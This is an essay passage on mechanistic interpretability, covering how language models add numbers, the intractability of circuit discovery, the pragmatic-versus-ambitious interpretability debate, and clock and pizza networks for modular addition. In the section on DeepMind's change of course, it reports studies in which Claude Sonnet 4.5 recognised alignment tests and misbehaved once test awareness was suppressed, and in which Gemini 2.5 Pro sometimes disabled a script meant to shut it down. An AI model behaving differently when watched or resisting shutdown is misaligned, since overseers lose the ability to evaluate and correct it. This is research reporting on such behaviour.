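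## Where no short explanation has been found

A network with 432 weights in ARC's AlgZoo still lacks a full explanation, so we should expect language models with billions of weights to be hard to explain. Even for a task as simple as adding two numbers below 100, researchers have published several accounts of how language models do it, and these appear at first to describe different mechanisms. One describes a large collection of rules of thumb, another describes a rotation of circles, and a third describes two calculations that run in parallel.

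### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. These models represent each number up to some limit as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer at once instead of writing one digit at a time as people do.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness here measures how close the right answer's logit comes to the highest logit, so a circuit could score 0.96 and still give a wrong number a higher logit than the right one.

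Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each operation. The team plotted when each neuron was active and found that many followed simple patterns. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds to any subtraction whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one input, such as whether it is even, and often pass that on to later neurons. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many such rules each raise its score a little. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of rule, although people had drawn up the list of types by looking at the plots.

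### How a patchwork shows up in the data

To test the rules, the researchers disabled all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums to which that type's rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. Then, for each sum, they disabled more and more of the neurons whose rules applied to it. Accuracy fell steadily, and much faster than when they disabled the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules. In Pythia, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

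We would expect this if many small contributions add up. Suppose each rule adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and the right answer leads by 1.2 on one sum, 2.7 on a second and 4.2 on a third. Removing three rules makes the model fail on the first sum, removing six makes it fail on the first two, and removing nine makes it fail on all three. No single rule is indispensable, whereas the network that adds modulo 113 needs each of its five frequencies. A small share of a language model's neurons is enough for arithmetic, but there is no comparably short list of what those neurons do.

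A gradual decline is weak evidence for a patchwork, because one algorithm with many redundant copies would produce the same decline. Stronger evidence is that the damage falls mainly on the sums that the rules cover. The account explains the model's own mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but the failed sums had more applicable rules on average than the correct ones. The rules' total push towards the right answer was smaller on the failed sums, but the difference was too slight to predict individual errors well.

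The rules also developed gradually. In Pythia, they were present at the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, 23,000 steps into a training run of 143,000. The model showed no sudden switch from one method to another like the one in grokking.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a very different conclusion after studying two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

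A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100 and a straight line. The resulting formula has nine terms: the number a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the four periods T. A line combined with a circle is a helix. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle, as in the modular network.

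| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight line can distinguish 95 from 195. Several circles are better than one, as in the modular network, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

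To check that the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the value that the formula gives for a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 7.2 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activation and 6.1 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of it. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit anything. The original helix did worse than the standard summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, which suggests that the activations contain further structure that these tasks use.

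The rest of the calculation is less completely explained. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, the neurons of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. With 1 per cent of its neurons working and the rest held at their averages, the model still answered 80 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of that performance. But they could not isolate how the neurons turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, the step that performs the addition.

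### Two paths for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the sum, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path handles the last digit, and contains a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. The answer is 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When Haiku was asked how it got the answer, its response described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, but the graph shows a different method.

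The model also uses the table entry for sums that aren't written with a plus sign. Anthropic's researchers found the same feature active when Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the year of publication should end in 5. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does addition. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unclear.

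### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | Share of behaviour explained | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama 3 8B, with rules for 91% of the main neurons | Which sums the model gets wrong |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | About 75% of the performance of GPT-J's main neurons | How the neurons combine a and b |
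| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Individual prompts, with no overall figure | How the model recognises when to add |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked, but the descriptions are easier to reconcile. Suppose a neuron uses the circle with period 10 and its input is cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9, where s is the sum. The input is 0.1 when the sum is 95, but about −0.09 when it is 94 or 96, which leaves the neuron inactive. The neuron is therefore active only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin's team would call it a heuristic, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it uses the helix, and it would do the same job as the last-digit feature in Haiku.

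Researchers still disagree about whether one rule produces all these neurons. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one method among several, and found the helix for the sum less influential in Llama than in the other two models. The idea "add the angles" is short, but predicting what the neurons do still takes a very long explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit uses 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons they studied.

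Research in 2026 has strengthened the case for circles. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds on separate circles. The model uses this group for sums, days of the week and months. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Changing the circles changed the month the model named. However, the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal, and they call their account compelling but incomplete. An intervention that strong can show what later layers are able to respond to, but not how much they rely on it in ordinary use.

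*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews both kinds of account and concludes that a unified understanding remains open. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model may contain both heuristics and an exact method. If so, a researcher who looks for either will find it, and it is more useful to ask how much each contributes to a given answer. One could test this by changing only the circle with period 10. If the model uses the circles to compute the answer, the last digit should change while the rest stays the same, for common and rare sums alike. If it uses a patchwork of heuristics, the effect should vary from sum to sum.

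### How hard it is to find a circuit

Short explanations may exist but be hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find various kinds of circuit grows with the size of the network in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They analysed networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. Transformers also contain such layers.

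A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the network's output when the others are removed. Finding the smallest one by trial and error means testing every set, and a network of 60 neurons has about 10¹⁸ sets. Adolfi's team proved that no method for finding it stays fast on all networks as they get larger, assuming P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists accept this assumption, which says that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

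| What the researcher wants | For one known input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | Intractable | Intractable, and harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| A small set of neurons to patch to get a chosen output | Intractable | Intractable |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Intractable | Intractable |
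| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Tractable | Unknown |

Keeping the network shallow doesn't help, and neither do the kinds of approximation the team examined. For the first four rows, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as we like. Efficient methods that are right only with high probability fail too.

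The last row is a deliberately weaker request, for what the team calls a quasi-minimal circuit. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time and stop just before the output changes, which takes at most one test per neuron. The resulting circuit can include unnecessary neurons and can fail on other inputs, as the two-unit network a − 2b shows. For the inputs 1 and 0, the output is 1. Removing b first changes nothing, and removing a then changes the output, so the circuit is a alone. If we try removing a first, the output changes immediately, so we keep both units, although b does nothing on this input. For the inputs 1 and 1, the smaller circuit gives 2 instead of 0.

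Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time when doing so has little effect, in practice solve this weaker problem. That would explain why the methods often find useful circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

These are worst-case results, and the proofs rely on networks built to be difficult. A trained network might have structure that makes the search easy. Programs that solve logic puzzles routinely handle large examples of problems that are intractable in the worst case, and researchers can translate several of the single-input circuit questions into such puzzles. Adolfi's team accepts that the search might be easier in trained networks but thinks the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods give inconsistent results. Poor methods could also explain those results, so the question seems open. Researchers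 also don't need the smallest circuit to explain a network. Méloux's team found many perfect circuits in its experiments, and the difficulty was choosing between them.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Results like these have led some researchers to give up on complete explanations as a near-term goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work with a measurable benefit for the safety of advanced AI. The team proposes to judge each project by a proxy task, an experiment on today's models whose success would be evidence of progress on the real goal. It also recommends trying simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, before complicated ones.

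The team gives technical and practical reasons. Superposition may extend across layers, self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret, and the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Models now also reason in long chains and use tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that simple methods can beat complex ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In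 another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first.

These examples show that partial understanding can be useful, but not that it is enough. The team says a core difficulty in the first kind of experiment is telling whether the intervention removed the model's awareness of being tested or had some other effect. Understanding the mechanism better is one of the few ways to find out.

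### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing, and isolated experiments to adding print statements and guessing from a few lines of output. Gao's other main argument is that future advanced systems may differ greatly from present ones, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to fail with some warning, if people know why it works.

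Gao's best evidence is that small, testable circuits have become easier to obtain, as in the weight-sparse networks. Cammarata's claim that ordinary neurons are already understandable would also support Gao's side if it holds up. DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to use at the frontier, and the inefficiency of the sparse networks supports that view for now.

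Others object to how the pragmatic approach judges research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead and must compete with methods that ignore the network's internals, so the research that survives this comparison may not be the research that produces understanding. A reader of DeepMind's post made the broader point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

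DeepMind's team concedes that open-ended research might produce the biggest discoveries and says that some of the field should pursue it. But the team thinks the next researcher to join would do more good on practical problems, because curiosity already draws too many people to open-ended work. It also notes that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one exercise, some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Such tests answer much of the objection about measuring progress, but a project that needs five years to pass one would still struggle.

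### The objection from complex systems

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for scaling down research on mechanistic interpretability because neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and weak interactions between them. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model of several terabytes into something a person can grasp. A short explanation would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

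Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument with earlier results from the field. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers looked at a second set of texts. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, worked intensively for months to find a group of components for one task, and these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model directly.

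The record so far casts doubt on promises of complete explanations soon, but critics who call the returns "roughly nonexistent" are too harsh. Their list omits the account of modular addition, which predicted which removals would break the network. DeepMind's team shares their disappointment but still credits the field with finding hidden goals and discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person.

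The analogy with weather is also weaker than it looks. Meteorologists can use averages and ignore individual molecules because air molecules are nearly interchangeable, but a neuron for sums ending in 5 isn't interchangeable with one for sums near 92. Work on arithmetic suggests a compromise. The circles are patterns across many neurons, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying, but researchers established their role by tracing them through particular layers and heads. The point about unusual cases still holds, since neither the heuristics nor the helix predicts very well which sums a model will get wrong.

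### What automation has changed

If each task took months to explain, as one did in the Chinchilla study, a full account of a large model would be impractical. Automation has reduced some of this work. DeepMind's team reports that AI agents can now carry out some kinds of investigation, and Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a research orientation alongside the pragmatic and ambitious ones. In 2026, language models described and checked large samples of neurons in models with more than 30 billion weights, and the decompiler from Huang's team automatically extracted short programs from small transformers.

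Automation saves the most effort in labelling parts and proposing hypotheses. It saves much less in working out how hundreds of thousands of labelled neurons combine, which nobody has yet automated for a large model. Faster experiments also do little to make the intractable searches feasible. If each test took a thousandth of the time, a researcher who tried every possible set of neurons could search a network with only ten more neurons in the same time, because each extra neuron doubles the number of sets. Automation will therefore help most where a trained network's structure lets a search skip nearly all of those sets, and nobody has shown how much of that structure language models have.

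## Which level of description explains

Many networks trained on the same addition task add the numbers as angles on circles, but the frequencies they use usually differ from one training run to the next. A list of frequencies therefore describes only one network. Some researchers would call the description in terms of circles the better explanation because it still holds after retraining. Others want the whole mechanism of a particular network, and others would rather explain the training that produced it.

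### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that even the method of addition can differ between networks. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many placed the numbers on circles, as the modulo 113 network did, but they used the circles in two ways. The clock method multiplies waves to find the position of a + b on the circle. The pizza method averages the points for a and b, without multiplication, to get a point inside the circle.

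We can try the pizza method on 3 + 6 modulo 7. The point for 3 is (−0.901, 0.434) and the point for 6 is (0.623, −0.782), so their average is (−0.139, −0.174), which lies at an angle of 231.4 degrees. This is half the sum of the two points' angles, so the network has to double it. That gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 modulo 7 has its average on the same line through the centre.

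| Sum | Direction of the average | Pizza score for 2 | Clock score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 | 1 |

Ordinary units can approximately double an angle t. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two units are enough to compute each absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a similar approximation of sin 2t. For 3 + 6, the approximate angle is 100 degrees, which is still closest to the position of 2.

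The two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. It is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the pizza method gives its least confident predictions for those pairs.

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was constant and so could not multiply. In the constant-attention network, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75 per cent. With one circle, the network's overall accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.

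When a network uses several circles, one can compensate where another is weak, but not equally well for every pair of numbers. The constant-attention network's main frequencies were 3, 17 and 44. If they have equal weight, the right answer's total score is 3 when the two numbers are the same. For the hardest pairs, which are 26 apart, like 5 and 31, it is only 0.53 + 0.03 + 0.34 = 0.90. This ignores the weaker waves at twice each frequency, which help such pairs a little. If another run doubled the frequencies, to 6, 34 and 29 modulo 59, the hardest pairs would be 13 apart instead. A clock network would give the right answer a score of 3 for every pair with either set of frequencies.

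The team mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. But only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on circles. The rest used arrangements such as lines and looping curves, which the team did not explain.

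### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A network works more loosely, with each frequency narrowing the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. In the modulo 113 network, frequency 35 ruled out a near miss at frequency 14 this way. The team found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clock, pizza and attention-free networks.

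In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined what enters the neurons at a single frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had released. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as averages of points on a circle do. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. In networks that received the two numbers' embeddings side by side rather than added together, the points instead formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions.

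The disagreement is partly about which part of the network to examine. Two networks can feed the same shape into their neurons and then process it differently. Zhong and colleagues measured the outputs on a scale from 0, where the right answer's logit depends only on a − b, to 1, where it doesn't depend on a − b at all. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. The shared algorithm explains how both kinds of network find the right answer, but not why the pizza network gives that answer a lower logit when a and b are 26 apart.

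### How the starting weights choose the frequencies

The frequencies differ between runs because the random starting weights differ. He and colleagues worked out how this happens in networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and while the weights are small, the frequencies grow independently. How fast a frequency grows depends on its current size and its misalignment D, the gap between the phase of the neuron's output wave and twice the phase of its input wave. Growth is proportional to cos D, so a frequency with no misalignment grows twice as fast as one of equal size with a D of 60 degrees. Training also gradually reduces D to zero. Because larger frequency components grow faster, a small early lead widens until one frequency dominates the neuron.

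He and colleagues proved this for neurons that square their input and start with small weights. The result explains why a neuron ends up with a single frequency, and which one, but not why a whole network uses only a few. Their network had 512 neurons for 23 numbers and used all 11 possible frequencies, while the modulo 113 transformer used 5 of 56.

### Variation in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can have the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights or activity differ. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) warns that training favours simple solutions so strongly that many networks may end up with effectively the same one, even when other solutions would fit brain data equally well.

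Other studies found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks with identical settings and got qualitatively different solutions that all gave the same outputs in training. The study reduced each network's dynamics to a graph, which made it possible to sort the networks into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between slow and fast rhythms. In most runs, the neurons behind the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others, but other parts of the internal structure varied. Analysing a single run would not have shown which of its features were typical.

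Properties that survive retraining are valuable because they probably come from the task, the design or the learning rule rather than from chance. But stability isn't what makes a description explanatory. The most stable fact about successful addition networks is that they add correctly, which is what we wanted to explain. We need the frequencies, which are among the least stable facts, to explain why one network poorly distinguishes numbers 26 apart and another poorly distinguishes numbers 13 apart.

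### Parts, activities and organisation

For mechanists, an explanation must identify a system's parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) calls this a central approach in the study of the brain and argues that some neural networks meet its requirements. The pizza account has this form. Its parts are circles and neurons, which average and take absolute values, and the outputs from three circles add up to a score.

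This standard leaves open how much detail to include, so even the full trace of a network's arithmetic would meet it. The paper's answer is to choose a description that is abstract but still detailed enough to run, and to match a model to a brain the way neuroscientists match one individual's brain to another's. Applied to retrained networks, this approach would leave out each neuron's position within its layer, which differs arbitrarily between runs, but keep the circles. It works less well if the networks learn different methods. We would then have to describe the clock and pizza mechanisms separately, much as biologists do with two species.

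### What a microprocessor shows about lesions

Followers of Marr think researchers should work out the problem and the algorithm before they interpret the parts. A well-known experiment supports them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

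Some transistor lesions made no difference, some stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. Even the transistors that only one game needed belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add binary digits. The usual reasoning in lesion studies would wrongly label a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". Ablating a neuron or attention head can mislead researchers in the same way.

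Knowing the task can prevent such mistakes, as number theory did for the networks that multiply modulo a prime. But we can't infer a network's algorithm from the task alone, since the clock and pizza algorithms solve the same problem. Even a good theory of the task can be misleading, as Newton's laws were for the orbit transformer. The view is defensible if researchers treat the task as a source of hypotheses, which they must then test inside the network.

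The chip experiment is also a weaker objection to mechanists than it may seem, because it shows that lesions alone don't reveal what a part does. A researcher who traced the signals entering and leaving the supposed Donkey Kong transistor, and tried other programs, could discover that it helps to add numbers. Mechanists ask for this kind of evidence about activities and organisation. It is easier to get from a chip than from a trained network, because engineers built the chip in clean layers, from transistors to logic gates to instructions, and a trained network may not have such layers.

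### Networks with no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that there is any compact account of what a large trained network does. They contrast noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but where a player who follows three rules will never lose, with Go, for which nobody knows a short set of rules for playing well. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many smaller ones that together matter a great deal.

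Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, and much of the world is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a balloon in a famous song is red. No general principle would let us derive these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. By contrast, fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend explaining the objective, the architecture and the learning rule, which people can understand and use to build new systems. They also reject the hope that a trained network can be summarised the way temperature summarises a gas, because neurons, unlike atoms, may keep the effects of everything the system has learned.

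However, the training recipe can't explain why a network has its particular solution, because recurrent networks trained with identical settings found different ones. Adding the random starting weights and the order of the examples would make the explanation complete, but it would no longer be short. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that the recipe explains what kinds of solution to expect, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

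Their argument is also about describing everything a capable system does, so it allows for short accounts of individual behaviours, such as how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. They accept that we can model simple parts of the world well, and that people may one day find a language that describes large networks compactly. Language models give some support to their doubts, since even the neurons that add two numbers took a very long description.

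### Fitting without rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, reach a similar conclusion from how networks generalise. Suppose some data follow a parabola, y = p + qx + rx². Someone who finds the three constants can predict y for any x, including values far outside the data. A network with millions of weights can instead fit a dense set of examples and fill in the gaps between them. It predicts well within the range of the examples and badly outside it, without representing the parabola as a rule. Hasson and his colleagues call this "direct fit" and think that brains work in much the same way.

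Hasson and colleagues give the example of FaceNet, a network with 140 million weights that reduces a picture of a face to a list of 128 numbers. Trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, it can recognise people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues argue that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if researchers left those faces out of the training set. They warn against treating patterns in the 128 numbers as design principles of the network, since those patterns mostly reflect how faces vary in the world.

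The addition networks don't fit this view well. Blind fitting gave the modulo 113 transformer a rule that also worked on pairs it hadn't seen in training. The task explains why the network arranges numbers in a circle, since addition modulo 113 is circular, and a defender could say that the network again reflects its data. But the task doesn't dictate five particular frequencies or a choice between averaging and multiplying. Direct fit seems a better description of the orbit transformer, whose force predictions followed no single law. Researchers therefore need to check case by case whether a network interpolates or follows a rule.

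### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that we can understand a mechanism by showing why it had to have its form, even if no short formula describes it. Biologists do this when they explain why fins evolved separately in several groups of swimming animals. The argument depends on what they call the contravariance principle, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

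One task counts as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second. For example, the small networks a − 2b and c + d both solve their task when the inputs are zeros and ones. If we make the task harder by also requiring an output of 0 when both inputs are 2, only c + d still solves it.

Cao and Yamins take their main evidence from vision. Networks trained only to label photographs predicted the activity of neurons in several visual areas of monkeys' brains. Untrained networks, earlier models and layers matched to the wrong brain area all did worse. Cao and Yamins think recognising objects is hard enough to force evolution and gradient descent towards similar solutions.

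The principle is true by definition, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining solutions are alike, because a smaller set can still contain very different members. Many systems may also share a feature because of their history or an accident, not because the task requires it. Cao and Yamins agree that their approach fails in such cases, and they treat the similarity of solutions as something to test. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks' representations have become more alike as the networks have grown larger and more capable, but adds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

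If Cao and Yamins are right, much of the research on toy tasks has a problem, because easy tasks allow many solutions. We should then expect networks trained on modular addition to arrive at different ones, such as the clock, the pizza and the unexplained lines and curves. Cao and Yamins advise researchers to start with realistic tasks, or at least to use networks just large enough for the simple ones.

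Architecture can also force a solution to have a particular feature, and we can prove this for the pizza network. Zhong and colleagues show that any weighted sum of the basic waves in a and b that treats the two numbers alike must contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Constant attention passes on only such sums at each frequency. The network's weakness on pairs on opposite sides of a circle therefore follows from its design, although the real network's neurons can partly compensate.

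### Several levels at once

Researchers who use causal abstraction don't have to choose a single level of description. A model with one variable, a + b modulo 59, can match the pizza network's answers. A model with a separate average for each circle can also match the network's differences in confidence. Both models are accurate if interventions on each have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

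This tolerance weakens the test, because flexible maps can make almost any algorithm pass. Every network is also trivially a causal model of itself, so, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a highly complex abstraction would have little point. A defender can treat passing intervention tests as a minimum requirement and use other standards to choose among the models that pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose such standards for explanations and call them explanatory virtues. They require an explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The other virtues include accuracy on known data, success on new data, simplicity, unification and an appeal to general laws.

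Unification measures how far an explanation connects separate observations. Suppose an explanation implies that two yes-or-no observations must agree, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of being a yes. The chance of two yeses is then 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the observations were independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, which is one bit here, and average it over the possible data.

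Simplicity is harder to define, because different measures can disagree. We could count the parts an explanation mentions or the bits needed to write it down. It takes about 20 bits to specify one active feature in a dictionary of a million, or two in a dictionary of a thousand. The first explanation mentions half as many parts but is no shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of the number of active features, discouraged unnecessary feature splitting.

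They find that circuit analysis does well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. These ratings are their own judgements. Their claim that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true is also debatable, since there is no reason to expect gradient descent to favour solutions that people find simple. They accept that the virtues overlap and sometimes conflict. For the constant-attention network, the pizza formula is slightly more complex than the clock formula, but the extra factor raises the variance explained from 75 to 99 per cent and is clearly worth including. The account based on the Chinese remainder theorem covers many more networks but gives less detail about each one.

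### A theory of how mechanisms form

Simon and colleagues hope to find general laws of the training process. They call the subject "learning mechanics" and expect it to predict broad properties of training, representations and performance from mathematical principles. They compare mechanistic interpretability to the biology of deep learning and say learning mechanics would be its physics.

The sharpness s of the loss is how steeply it curves in its most curved direction. For the loss ½sx² and a learning rate η, each training step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so x shrinks. If s is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so x swings back and forth by growing amounts. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 in this example. When researchers train real networks on all their data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near it.

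This law holds for many networks, but it doesn't describe what any of them has learned. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They want it to work alongside interpretability by establishing when common assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions or that circuits occupy only a few components. They also accept that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that theories of smaller pieces are already useful, for example in choosing training settings for large networks. The account of competing frequencies shows how learning mechanics and interpretability could be more closely connected, since it starts from the equations of training and arrives at a mechanism that researchers had already found.

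### Seven answers about one network

We can compare the positions by how each explains why the constant-attention network gives the right answer a low score when the two numbers are 26 apart.

| Position | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|
| Mechanists | On the three circles, the averages of such pairs lie only 0.53, 0.03 and 0.34 from the centre |
| Followers of Marr | The network adds on circles by averaging and doubling, which gives a weak signal for opposite points |
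| Lillicrap and Kording | Gradient descent trained a network whose constant attention cannot multiply |
| Hasson and colleagues | The network fitted its examples well enough to answer correctly, and nothing in training required equal confidence |
| Cao and Yamins | Any solution that adds the waves symmetrically must have this kind of weakness |
| Causal abstraction | A model with an average for each circle predicts the low score, while one with only a + b does not |
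| Learning mechanics | Frequencies 3, 17 and 44 had the advantage in the starting weights |

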